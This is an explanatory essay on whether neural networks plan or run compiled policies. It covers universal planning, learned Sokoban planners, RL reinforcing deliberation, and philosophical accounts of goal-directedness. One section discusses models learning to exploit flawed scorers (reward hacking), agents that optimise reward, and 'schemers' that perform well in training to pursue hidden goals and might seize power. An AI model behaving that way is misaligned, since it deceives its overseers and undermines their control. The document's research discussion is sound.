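Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed plans that specify a reaction to every situation a robot might meet, so that it never has to stop and replan. Ginsberg (1989) replied in *Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea* that such plans grow exponentially with the number of facts. Compression doesn't prevent this growth in general. With 30 true-or-false facts, there are 2^30 possible situations, and if the plan chooses between two actions in each, there are 2^(2^30) possible plans. A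 scheme that can represent any of these plans needs at least 2^30 bits, about 134 megabytes, for most of them. With 100 facts, most plans would be too large for any computer to store.

This argument applies to arbitrary tables, and useful plans are rarely arbitrary. Schoppers answered that reaction plans can exploit the structure of a problem and store the results of earlier planning. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) described a program that solved, without planning ahead, a block-stacking problem that Ginsberg had used as a challenge. The program succeeded partly because it referred to blocks by their current role, such as "the block I am looking at", rather than by name, so a single rule could cover every block. Chess supports this side of the argument, since 270 million parameters are enough for strong play but far too few to list all chess positions.

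Later results concern particular planning problems instead of arbitrary tables. Selman (1994), in *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity*, considered reactive plans that always reach the goal in the fewest steps. He showed that even for stacking blocks, the size of such plans cannot be bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Such a collapse would surprise complexity theorists in roughly the same way as P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve.

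Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, dropped the demand for shortest plans. They showed that, unless the same collapse occurs, no universal plan that is both compact and fast can meet even the weak requirement of reaching the goal whenever it is reachable. Dropping either condition makes the task trivial, because a plan with unlimited time can run a search and a plan with unlimited space can be a complete table. For a restricted class of problems, they also found compact and fast plans that avoid this result by acting partly at random.

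These theorems concern problems that can grow without limit, whereas a chessboard always has 64 squares. They also apply only to policies that solve every solvable case, so a policy that solves 95% of them is consistent with the theorems. The theorems do contradict the claim that search can always be compiled without loss, at least for hard problems of unlimited size.

### Shortcuts that are exact

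For some computations, a compiled answer can be exact and not just a good approximation. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) studies automata, machines that have a fixed set of states and change state by a fixed rule each time they read an input. A light switch is an automaton with two states. Suppose the light is off at first and the switch then reads 1,024 inputs, each of which may or may not be a press. To find out whether the light is on at the end, one can follow it through every change, or count the presses and check whether the total is odd.

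A more general shortcut works for every automaton. Each input corresponds to a rule that gives the next state for every current state, and two consecutive rules can be combined into one. A network can therefore combine the rules for neighbouring inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,024 inputs. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can do this with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. For a large class of automata, the number of layers does not depend on the length. The transformers they trained on a variety of automata also learned shallow solutions, although these were less reliable on sequences unlike the training data.

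The result doesn't show that a few layers can replace a search, because a planner has to choose among many paths and an automaton follows only one. But working out where a given plan would lead is often the same kind of step-by-step computation that an automaton does, and a network may get it exactly right without going through the steps. The number of layers in a network is therefore not enough to tell whether it computes consequences, and a "shortcut" in Liu and colleagues' sense isn't necessarily a learned heuristic.

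### Policies that keep some of the search

Two planning papers from 2026 compile much of a search into a policy and measure how much remains outside it. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) trained a network in a loop like AlphaZero's, but with a different search. The network estimates how many steps remain to the goal after each possible action, and a weighted version of A* uses these estimates to decide which partial plans to extend. When the search finds a plan, the number of steps left in the plan at each point is an upper bound on the remaining distance, and training uses these bounds to correct the estimates. After training, the network can still guide a search, or it can act as a policy by always taking the action with the lowest estimate.

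| Test | Solved as a policy | Solved with search |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 100% | 79% |
| Spanner | 100% | 27% |
| Transport | 73% | 57% |
| Floortile | 20% | 28% |
| Sokoban, competition tasks | 14% | 32% |
| Sokoban, 10 × 10 grid with four boxes | 68% | 100% |

In Blocksworld, the network trained on problems with fewer than 30 blocks and solved ones with up to 488 without search. Adding search made it perform worse. Aichmüller and colleagues explain that the largest tasks offer so many actions that the search soon reaches its limit of 10,000 steps or one hour. On tasks larger than those in training, the network also remains better at ranking the actions in one situation than at comparing situations. A policy needs only the ranking, while A* search has to compare partial plans that have reached different situations. Search helps in Sokoban, however, where a player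 pushes boxes around a warehouse and a single bad push can leave a box stuck for good. The policy solved 681 of the 1,000 small Sokoban puzzles, and with a more generous limit the search solved them all, after examining 207 possibilities on average.

The choice of search during training also mattered. An AlphaZero-style version with the same kind of network solved only 31% of the Blocksworld tasks and none in six of the ten competition domains, though the paper acknowledges that it might do better with more computation.

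In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026), a policy marks the decisions that still need search. The language model GPT-6 Astra writes a set of rules for a whole domain, and the rules refer to objects by role, much as Chapman's program did. An ordinary rule has to work for every object it permits, so the program can pick any of them. A *choose rule* needs only one of its candidates to work, so the program tries one and comes back for another if it fails. The program never backtracks if there are no choose rules, but with two candidates at each of 20 choose-rule decisions, it may have to examine about two million sequences of choices.

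Drexler and colleagues show why some domains need choose rules in addition to ordinary ones. Ordinary rules are quick to evaluate and, in this system, always lead to plans of moderate length. If they could solve every task in an NP-hard domain, one at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check, then P would equal NP. Even with choose rules, the same guarantee of moderate length excludes the Towers of Hanoi, where the shortest plan for d discs takes 2^d − 1 moves. The obstacle there is the length of the plan rather than the size of the policy, since a short and well-known rule solves the puzzle.

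The learned policies solved 1,709 of 1,890 test tasks, more than any of three standard planners that search. Dividing the tasks by whether the learned policy contains choose rules changes the picture:

| Tasks | Learned policies | Levitron | LAMA | BFWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 in domains where the policy never searches | 1,486 | 1,117 | 1,034 | 867 |
| 390 in domains where the policy sometimes searches | 223 | 281 | 234 | 247 |

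When the language model could write a policy that needed no search, that policy almost always worked, even though most of the training tasks were far smaller than the test tasks. Most of these policies also cost less than $2.50 each to produce. In the harder domains, all three standard planners did better than the learned policies, which try their candidates in an arbitrary order. Better rules can shorten this search. In Sokoban, for example, a box pushed into a corner that isn't a goal can never come out, so a rule that recognises such corners lets the program skip those pushes.

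## The view that training can reward thinking about outcomes

The chess networks described so far learned from a search. Many other networks learn only by trial and error, acting and then changing in response to reward. Some researchers think such a network can learn to think about outcomes, even though nobody gives it a search procedure or a model of its environment. They reject the common view that, without these, it can learn only reactions. If thinking about outcomes tends to produce better actions, a process that reinforces whatever came before success can reinforce the thinking as well as the actions.

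### How a reward for success can reinforce thinking

Large networks that learn by trial and error usually use *policy gradient* methods. The network makes many attempts at a task, and training raises the probability of the steps that came before reward. Those steps may include deliberation, such as the reasoning a language model writes before its answer.

Suppose a policy can either think before it answers or react immediately. It thinks with probability p = 0.1. It succeeds 90% of the time when it thinks and 50% of the time when it reacts, and each success earns a reward of 1. A single parameter θ sets p through the logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), so a higher θ makes thinking more likely. The average reward is

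J = 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p)

and it changes with θ at the rate

dJ/dθ = (0.9 − 0.5) × p(1 − p) = 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036

This is positive, so training makes thinking more likely, although the reward depends only on success.

Counting attempts gives the same number. In REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, each success after thinking pushes θ up in proportion to 1 − p, or 0.9, and each success after reacting pushes it down in proportion to p, or 0.1. In 100 attempts, the policy thinks 10 times on average and succeeds in 9 of them, for a total upward push of 8.1. It reacts in the other 90 and succeeds in 45, for a total downward push of 4.5. The net push is 3.6 upward, or 0.036 per attempt, so training makes thinking more likely even though reacting produced five times as many successes.

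Training can also make thinking rarer. If thinking reduces reward by 0.5, perhaps because the task penalizes delay, the gradient becomes (0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5) × 0.09 = −0.009. The gradient also becomes negative if thinking carries no penalty but the reaction comes to succeed 95% of the time, since (0.9 − 0.95) × 0.09 = −0.0045. Reactions do improve during training, because successful reactions are reinforced too, so the same training rule can build a habit of planning and later replace it with learned reactions.

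The gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of thinking, so training can't reinforce thinking that never happens. At p = 0.001 the gradient is about 0.0004, a ninetieth of its value at p = 0.1. "Thinking" in this example means any step that raises the chance of success, and it need not involve consequences. If counting to ten improved a policy's answers, training would reinforce that too. The argument therefore shows that trial and error can produce planning where planning helps, but we would have to measure a particular network to find out whether it did.

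### When thinking stops paying

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, give a more general version of this argument. At each step, their agent takes either an ordinary action or a *thought action*, which changes only its internal state. Thought actions earn nothing and delay later rewards, and each step of delay multiplies the value of those rewards by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1. Hanna and Corrado prove that an improvement step, which switches each choice to whatever looks best given the agent's current behaviour, selects a thought action only if

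γ × (value after the thought) > value of every immediate action

With γ = 0.9, the thought has to raise the expected value by more than 11%. The agent must therefore already have a better way of acting that the thought can trigger.

Hanna and Corrado give the example of an agent in a corridor of ten positions with a reward at the right-hand end. The agent has two internal states. In the first it always walks left, and in the second it always walks right. After one round of improvement, an agent in the first state switches to the second and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it walks right without switching if it is already near the goal. After ten rounds, it never switches, because it has learned to walk right in both states. Hanna and Corrado prove that a perfect policy in their model never thinks (switches states) before acting, because the agent could earn the same reward sooner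 by taking the same action immediately.

The proof assumes that the policy can store the right action for every situation. A network with limited capacity may not be able to, for the same reason that a complete table of plans quickly becomes too large. Thinking would then still help in situations for which the network hasn't stored the right action. Hanna and Corrado leave limited capacity to future work, but suggest that it could make thinking more useful.

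They also tested whether language models meet their condition by asking 11 models to add five four-digit numbers, either directly or after text that worked through the running totals. The text helped every model. Accuracy rose from 5% to 96% for one model in the Qwen family and from 0.3% to 28.5% for the model that gained least. But the researchers supplied the running totals, so the models had only one addition left to do. The test shows that the right intermediate text raises the chance of success, but not how often these models would write such text themselves. The value of p in the example above depends on how often they would.

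Thought actions needn't involve any look-ahead. In another experiment, Hanna and Corrado pretrained an agent to walk to one of two corners of a small grid, depending on which of two symbols it had last seen or output. They then rewarded it for visiting both corners in order. The agent learned to output the first symbol, walk to the first corner, output the second symbol and walk to the second corner. It learned the task much faster than an agent that could not output symbols. Each symbol triggered a skill the agent already had, and the agent did not need to predict where a step would lead.

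### Networks that learned to plan in Sokoban

Trial and error has produced something closer to planning in Sokoban, a box-pushing game. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used policy gradients to train a recurrent network on Sokoban, without building in a search procedure or a model of the game. The network ran its three layers three times before every move and carried its internal state from one move to the next. Guez and colleagues note that earlier work, including a 2018 study by Wang and colleagues of the prefrontal cortex as a learning system, had supported the idea that general recurrent networks can learn such behaviour, but that thorough demonstrations were missing.

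After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of test levels. A rival design with a built-in component for simulating future moves solved 84%. However, an ordinary network without recurrence solved 96%, so a high score is weak evidence of planning. Guez and colleagues found the network's improvement with extra time more telling. When they made it wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level, its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

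Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. To find plans, they trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one set of probes predicted whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Probes given the network's internal state did far better than probes given only the board. The predicted directions formed connected routes across the board from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be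 blocked.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's plans. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then altered the network's internal state so that the probes would output "never" along the short route and a direction leading onto the long one. An intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with vectors from untrained probes.

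| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the player the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same with untrained probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Push a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same with untrained probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results with untrained probes varied widely between probes, but the trained probes did better in every layer. Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the network saved during training and found that it began to benefit from extra time at about the same point that the probes could first read its plans. Together these results are good evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a better route replaces a poor one.

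In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found similar plans on standard hard levels, where a probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also saw that the player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, so a four-step circle lost 0.4, while solving a level earned 10. Ignoring discounting and the smaller rewards for single boxes, such a circle increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of solving the level by more than four percentage points.

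Several experiments suggest that the circles gave the network time to plan. Most circles began in the first five steps of a level, and the plan improved faster during circles than at other times. Making the network wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equally long wait, the network then followed the same course for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Much as in the calculation with p, training penalized the delay itself but reinforced delaying because the plans that followed were better.

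The benefit of thinking time also changed during training, with most of it appearing within the first 70 million steps. It then grew a little and levelled off on hard levels, but slowly declined on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network developed better heuristics for when to think on medium levels. The decline could mean that learned heuristics replaced planning, but a network that already takes the time it needs would also gain less from a forced wait.

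It is less clear that the network searches. The same researchers looked for a representation of how good each plan was and didn't find one. They also didn't find several complete plans held at once. They report with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans and choose the best. A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), traces how the network's parameters build a route. Some parts of the network's internal state, called path channels, each represent a direction of movement. Activity on a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in that direction. Learned connections extend a route one square at a time, from boxes and from targets. Obstacles produce negative activity, which travels back along the route and erases its last steps, so that another route can take over. Where routes conflict, the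 stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Erasing stored information from 59 path channels at each step cut the network's success rate by 57.6%, while erasing it from the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing it from a random 37 of the path channels still cut success by 41.3%. Strengthening the connections that extend routes by a factor of 1.4 let the network solve a level on a 40 × 40 board, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. These connections amount to a partial model of what moves do, which the network learned even though its training method is called "model-free". The network plans, since its moves depend on the routes it represents. Whether it also searches depends on whether competition between pieces of a route counts as comparing candidates.

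Sokoban suits this kind of learning unusually well because the network's internal state has the same grid layout as the board, and each square mainly affects its neighbours. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network without recurrence and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

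### Written deliberation in language models

A language model can deliberate in text, which makes part of its thinking easier to observe. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) compared two small, similarly sized models, one from the Qwen family and one from Llama. Both learned to play Countdown, in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

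The researchers counted four behaviours in the models' text: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. To test whether this mattered, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples of these behaviours and then repeated the reinforcement learning. With examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen had. Examples of equal length filled with placeholder text left it at roughly 30–35%, so longer answers alone did not help. Examples with the right behaviours but wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, which suggests that the behaviours mattered more to Llama's improvement than correct solutions did.

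When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and checking and reduced subgoals and working backward. But subgoals remained when the examples paired them only with backtracking, and so did working backward. So training can reduce a behaviour that sounds like planning when other behaviours increase the reward more, at least in a game where trying combinations works well. Later in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" and tried one solution after another until it found the right one. It may have moved the checking into the network's internal computation, which would be a partial form of compiling, but we can't tell from the text alone.

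These results fit the factor p(1 − p). Llama rarely backtracked, so reinforcement learning had little backtracking to reinforce. The examples raised p, and reinforcement learning then strengthened the behavior. *SkillFactory* (2025) reports that the examples need not come from a stronger model. Its method rearranges a model's own attempts into texts that demonstrate checking and retrying, fine-tunes the model on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. The resulting model does better on harder versions of the task.

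Such training sometimes rewards more than success. Hanna and Corrado point out that DeepSeek also rewarded its reasoning model R1 for placing its thinking between the proper markers. This encouraged the format directly, though not any particular way of thinking.

### Does reinforcement learning teach thinking or bring it out?

If reinforcement needs some thinking to start from, it may add little of its own. The evidence for this usually comes from *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Yue and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning often improves pass@1, but that at large k the trained model does about as well as the base model, or worse. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 2% to 80%. The base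 model already had a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so pass@256 hardly changes.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. The base model wrote the text, and signals from the reasoning model determined when to activate particular kinds of reasoning in the base model. For models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered roughly 76% of performance. The figure was very different for models trained to copy another model's reasoning, so the two kinds of training seem to teach different things.

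This objection to the present view is weaker than it first appears. In the worked example, training changed only how often the policy thinks, and its success rate when thinking stayed at 90%. A policy that learns when to think has still learned to plan more often if its thinking concerns outcomes. Engineers now train this choice on purpose, and *When2Think* (2026) is one of several methods that teach a model whether to reason and for how long. The elicitation results do count against the stronger claim that trial and error creates the thinking.

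Some recent studies defend a version of that stronger claim. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the total number of solvable problems did not rise because even more became unsolvable. An unchanged pass@256 can therefore hide both learning and forgetting. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

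That last result seems to conflict with an explanation in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same problem, so if all of them fail, no attempt looks better than another and the model learns nothing. The details of the training rule presumably explain the difference. The paper's remedy is to add a few worked solutions from a teacher for problems at the edge of the model's ability, and then return to reinforcement learning.

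Experiments with artificial tasks make it easier to tell what a model knew beforehand. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compares models that had learned the component skills of a task with models that had memorized answers to the combined task. Reinforcement learning on the models with component skills produced solutions that the same models had not matched before that training, even with many attempts. For the models that had memorized answers, the versions from before reinforcement learning caught up within 32 attempts, so the training had added only reliability. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an artificial grammar. The base model had the primitive steps and some weak chains of steps, and reinforcement learning assembled them into complete procedures.

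These findings suggest that both sides may be right about different tasks. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains at 128 attempts only when earlier training had not covered the task heavily and the practice problems were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Earlier training already covers mathematics and coding heavily, and Yue and colleagues found no such gain there. The length of training also matters. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), short training mostly changed the format of answers, while longer training also modestly improved reasoning. About 86% of the measured strengthening of internal features occurred in the first 50 steps. A February 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, still describes the debate as unresolved.

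Part of the difficulty is defining a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) says that training expands a model's capability if the trained model solves a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. Taken literally, this definition is almost impossible to satisfy, because a language model normally gives every possible next word some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution of permitted length by chance. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in a billion to one in two, it seems odd to say that the model could solve the problem all along. In practice, the question is how unlikely a way of thinking was before training reinforced it.

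### What the planning is for

Even if training selects for planning, it may not select for a particular goal. Suppose the policy in the worked example can approach a programming task in two ways. It can work out how to write the program the user asked for, or it can work out what the scorer will accept. If the scorer is accurate, both approaches succeed 90% of the time and the update favours neither. If some scorers have flaws, the second approach might succeed 95% of the time, and training would favour it. If the designers catch and penalize solutions that exploit those flaws, its success rate might fall to 85%, and training would favour the first. Training can only select between goals that lead to different rewards in the situations it contains.

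A model may also pursue the reward itself, which differs from trying to satisfy the scorer because the reward is the number that training computes from the score. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people too readily assume that reinforcement learning produces agents that aim at reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. A Sokoban player of this kind would leave the boxes where they are if it could collect the points some other way. Turner objects that reward works by changing the network's parameters, which strengthens the computations that came before the reward, and these need not be about reward.

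The worked example supports him on this point. The update strengthened thinking because thinking preceded success, and the policy didn't need a concept of reward. The plans that researchers read from the Sokoban networks also concern boxes, targets and routes. But the networks earned points in training by putting boxes on targets, so the plans don't show what the networks would do if earning points required something else.

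A note added in 2023 restricts Turner's argument to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE, so it doesn't cover a program like AlphaZero, which explicitly searches for moves with a high predicted value. The argument also shows only that reward-seeking isn't automatic, not that it is unlikely. Mallen and Shlegeris treat it as one possibility in Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They expect an AI to have the *cognitive patterns*, including motives, that lead to behaviour which causes training to keep those patterns. Pursuing reward can do this because it leads to high reward. So can a mixture of narrower habits that work in different contexts, or an almost arbitrary long-term goal, if the AI recognizes that performing well in training will help it reach that goal later.

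Each of these motives could rest on the same ability to plan and produce the same behaviour in training, but which one an AI has may matter a great deal afterwards. In the discussion of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, one participant thinks an AI that pursues reward or something close to it would probably behave much the same once deployed as it did in training. The participant worries far more about *schemers*, which perform well in training as a means to a long-term goal and might seize power once they could.

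These motives can produce the same rewarded behaviour, so predictions also depend on which ones a network learns most easily. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that an AI that can deliberate may reflect on its own motives and change them, an influence the original model leaves out.

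## The view that what matters is what the system would do

Two networks can behave alike throughout training even if one has the goal of getting reward and the other has the goal of putting boxes on targets. Their behavior differs only where the two goals require different actions. Some philosophers and AI researchers define having a goal by such *dispositions*, meaning what a system would do if various conditions arose, much as a glass is fragile because it would break if dropped. On this account, a system aims at an outcome if it would act to bring that outcome about across a suitable range of circumstances, whatever procedure it uses.

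The case for this view is largely practical. Someone who relies on a system, or has to guard against it, needs to know what it will do when conditions change. A search and a compiled policy that would act alike under all conditions are equally useful and dangerous. People also often predict the behavior of other people and animals well by attributing goals to them, despite knowing hardly anything about how brains work.

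### The same end from different starts

In the middle of the twentieth century, Gerd Sommerhoff and later the philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to say what makes a creature goal-directed without mentioning its thoughts. Okasha (2022) reviews their proposals in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. Nagel required *plasticity*, the ability to reach a goal from several starting points and by several paths, and *persistence*, the ability to stay on course despite disturbances by making compensating adjustments. A mouse in a row of three squares, with cheese in one of the end squares, meets both conditions if it finds the cheese from any square and returns to it after being moved away. The human body also meets them when it keeps the water content of the blood at about 90%.

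A marble in a bowl does this too. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and returns if someone pushes it. To exclude the marble, Nagel adopted a further requirement from Sommerhoff called orthogonality, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, physical law must allow the disturbance and the correction to vary independently, so that only the system's organization connects them. The marble fails this requirement because its position and the slope of the bowl determine the force that pulls it back. But moving a mouse to the left exerts no force to the right, so its nervous system has to produce the turn back.

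Nagel wanted a purely behavioural definition partly because observers can't see the inner program that the biologist Ernst Mayr thought essential to goal-directed processes. Okasha objects that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how we find out that it is. We may have to watch a mouse to learn that it is after cheese, even if something in its brain makes this true.

Daniel Dennett gave the behavioural approach a different basis in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). An observer could in principle predict the mouse from the physics of its body, but it is far easier to assume that it wants cheese, believes that the cheese is on the right, and will do what makes sense given both. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance, and held that attributing beliefs and desires to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. His account leaves open how much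 the attribution has to help, and whether a successful prediction could be a coincidence. Recent formal definitions address these problems differently.

### Three definitions applied to a mouse

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This excludes things that achieve a result only by accident, such as a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

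In their mouse example, the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse has to choose a direction without seeing it. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up in the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite one. Its chances of getting the cheese are

choose right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

choose left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

Suppose a mouse on ice must choose between a left and a right square, and the cheese is usually on the right. If the mouse wants cheese, it should choose right. If the experimenters start putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, it should choose left instead. It should also choose left if, with the cheese still usually on the right, the ice changes so that the mouse reaches its chosen square only a quarter of the time. The mouse is an agent if its choice follows such changes once it is aware of them.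 To separate the mouse's goal from its means, the experimenters can arrange that its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it wanted to reach a particular square only to get the cheese.

Under this definition, the mouse may learn of a change through repeated trials, so the definition is much broader than planning. It also covers a mouse that learns purely by habit, which would switch sides after enough failures. Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only in combination with the process that created it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. They say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning, because the finished network no longer learns, but training in a changed environment would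 have produced a different policy. To apply the definition to foresight, one therefore has to specify how much new experience the system may have before it must adapt.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define what it is to intend a particular outcome. In the simplest version, an agent that takes action a intends outcome o if guaranteeing that some other action a′ would also cause o makes a′ just as good for the agent:

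value of a ≤ value of a′ with o guaranteed

Suppose the mouse can now see the cheese on the right, the ice is gone, and a board in the right-hand square squeaks. Going right is worth 1 and going left is worth 0. If the mouse were certain to get the cheese whichever way it went, going left would also be worth 1, so the mouse intended to get the cheese. If the board were certain to squeak either way, going left would still be worth 0, so the squeak was only a side effect.

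An agent may also have several reasons for one action. Suppose the right-hand square holds both cheese and a warm nest, each worth 1, and the effort of getting there subtracts 0.5, so going is worth 1.5. If only the cheese were guaranteed, staying put would be worth 1, so the mouse would still go, and the same holds for the nest. If both were guaranteed, staying would be worth 2, and the mouse would stay. The full definition therefore requires a set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would remove the reason to act. Every outcome in the set must be needed for this, so the squeak is never included.

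These values are calculated from the agent's own beliefs, which outsiders can rarely inspect. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which a system intended an outcome if it changes what it does once that outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that acts optimally under every possible change and switches actions only when it gains by switching. Real systems don't meet this condition exactly, so the behavioural version can give wrong answers. For example, the language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that the model had intended to teach the user. More likely, the added sentence drew the model's attention to what the text was about.

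MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a degree. Following Dennett, they ask how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. For a single decision with k possible actions, their measure is

MEG = max over β of the average of [ log π_β(action | situation) − log(1/k) ]

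Here π_β models an imperfect pursuer of the goal, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). It acts at random when β is zero and picks the best action more reliably as β grows. The name "maximum entropy goal-directedness" comes from π_β being the most random policy that does equally well, so predictions based on it require as few assumptions as possible beyond the goal and the level of skill.

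Suppose the mouse sees the cheese and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because the measure shows only that the cheese governs the behaviour.

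The score also depends on which situations the mouse meets. Applying the formula to a mouse that ignores the cheese and always turns right gives a revealing comparison:

| Mouse | Score if the cheese is on the right half the time | Score if it is on the right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes toward the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes toward the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always turns right | 0 | 0.37 |
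| Picks a side at random | 0 | 0 |

If the cheese is usually on the right, the mouse that ignores the cheese looks more interested in it than the clumsy mouse that follows it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the situations a system ordinarily meets. They suggest that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from spurious ones.

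The score also depends on which goal researchers test for. If the utility function can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the top score, since one can always say that the system wanted to do exactly what it did. If researchers test for the wrong goal, a strongly goal-directed system may score low. In a small grid world, the score for the true reward also fell as the researchers enlarged the goal area, because more policies then did well without being directed at the goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as evidence of goal-directedness, and think that reading a network's algorithm directly could have advantages if researchers learn to do it. This brings them fairly close to Okasha's distinction between finding out that something has a goal and saying what it is to have one.

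### A machine that looks up every answer

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) makes the best-known objection to dispositional accounts. Block imagines a machine whose programmers have listed every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. It repeats this for each new sentence, matching the whole exchange so far. The machine would reply sensibly whatever anybody typed, so it has the right dispositions as well as the right behaviour. Yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers.

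A lookup table could also control a body. Senses with limited resolution can deliver only a finite number of different inputs in an hour, so a robot mouse could look up everything it had sensed so far and make the listed movement. It would reach the cheese from any square and change sides when its experience of the ice gave it reason to, without working out where a step would lead. Block claims only that some inner processes, including looking up every answer, rule out intelligence. He doesn't require intelligent beings to think as humans do, and he would call it chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians because their minds worked differently.

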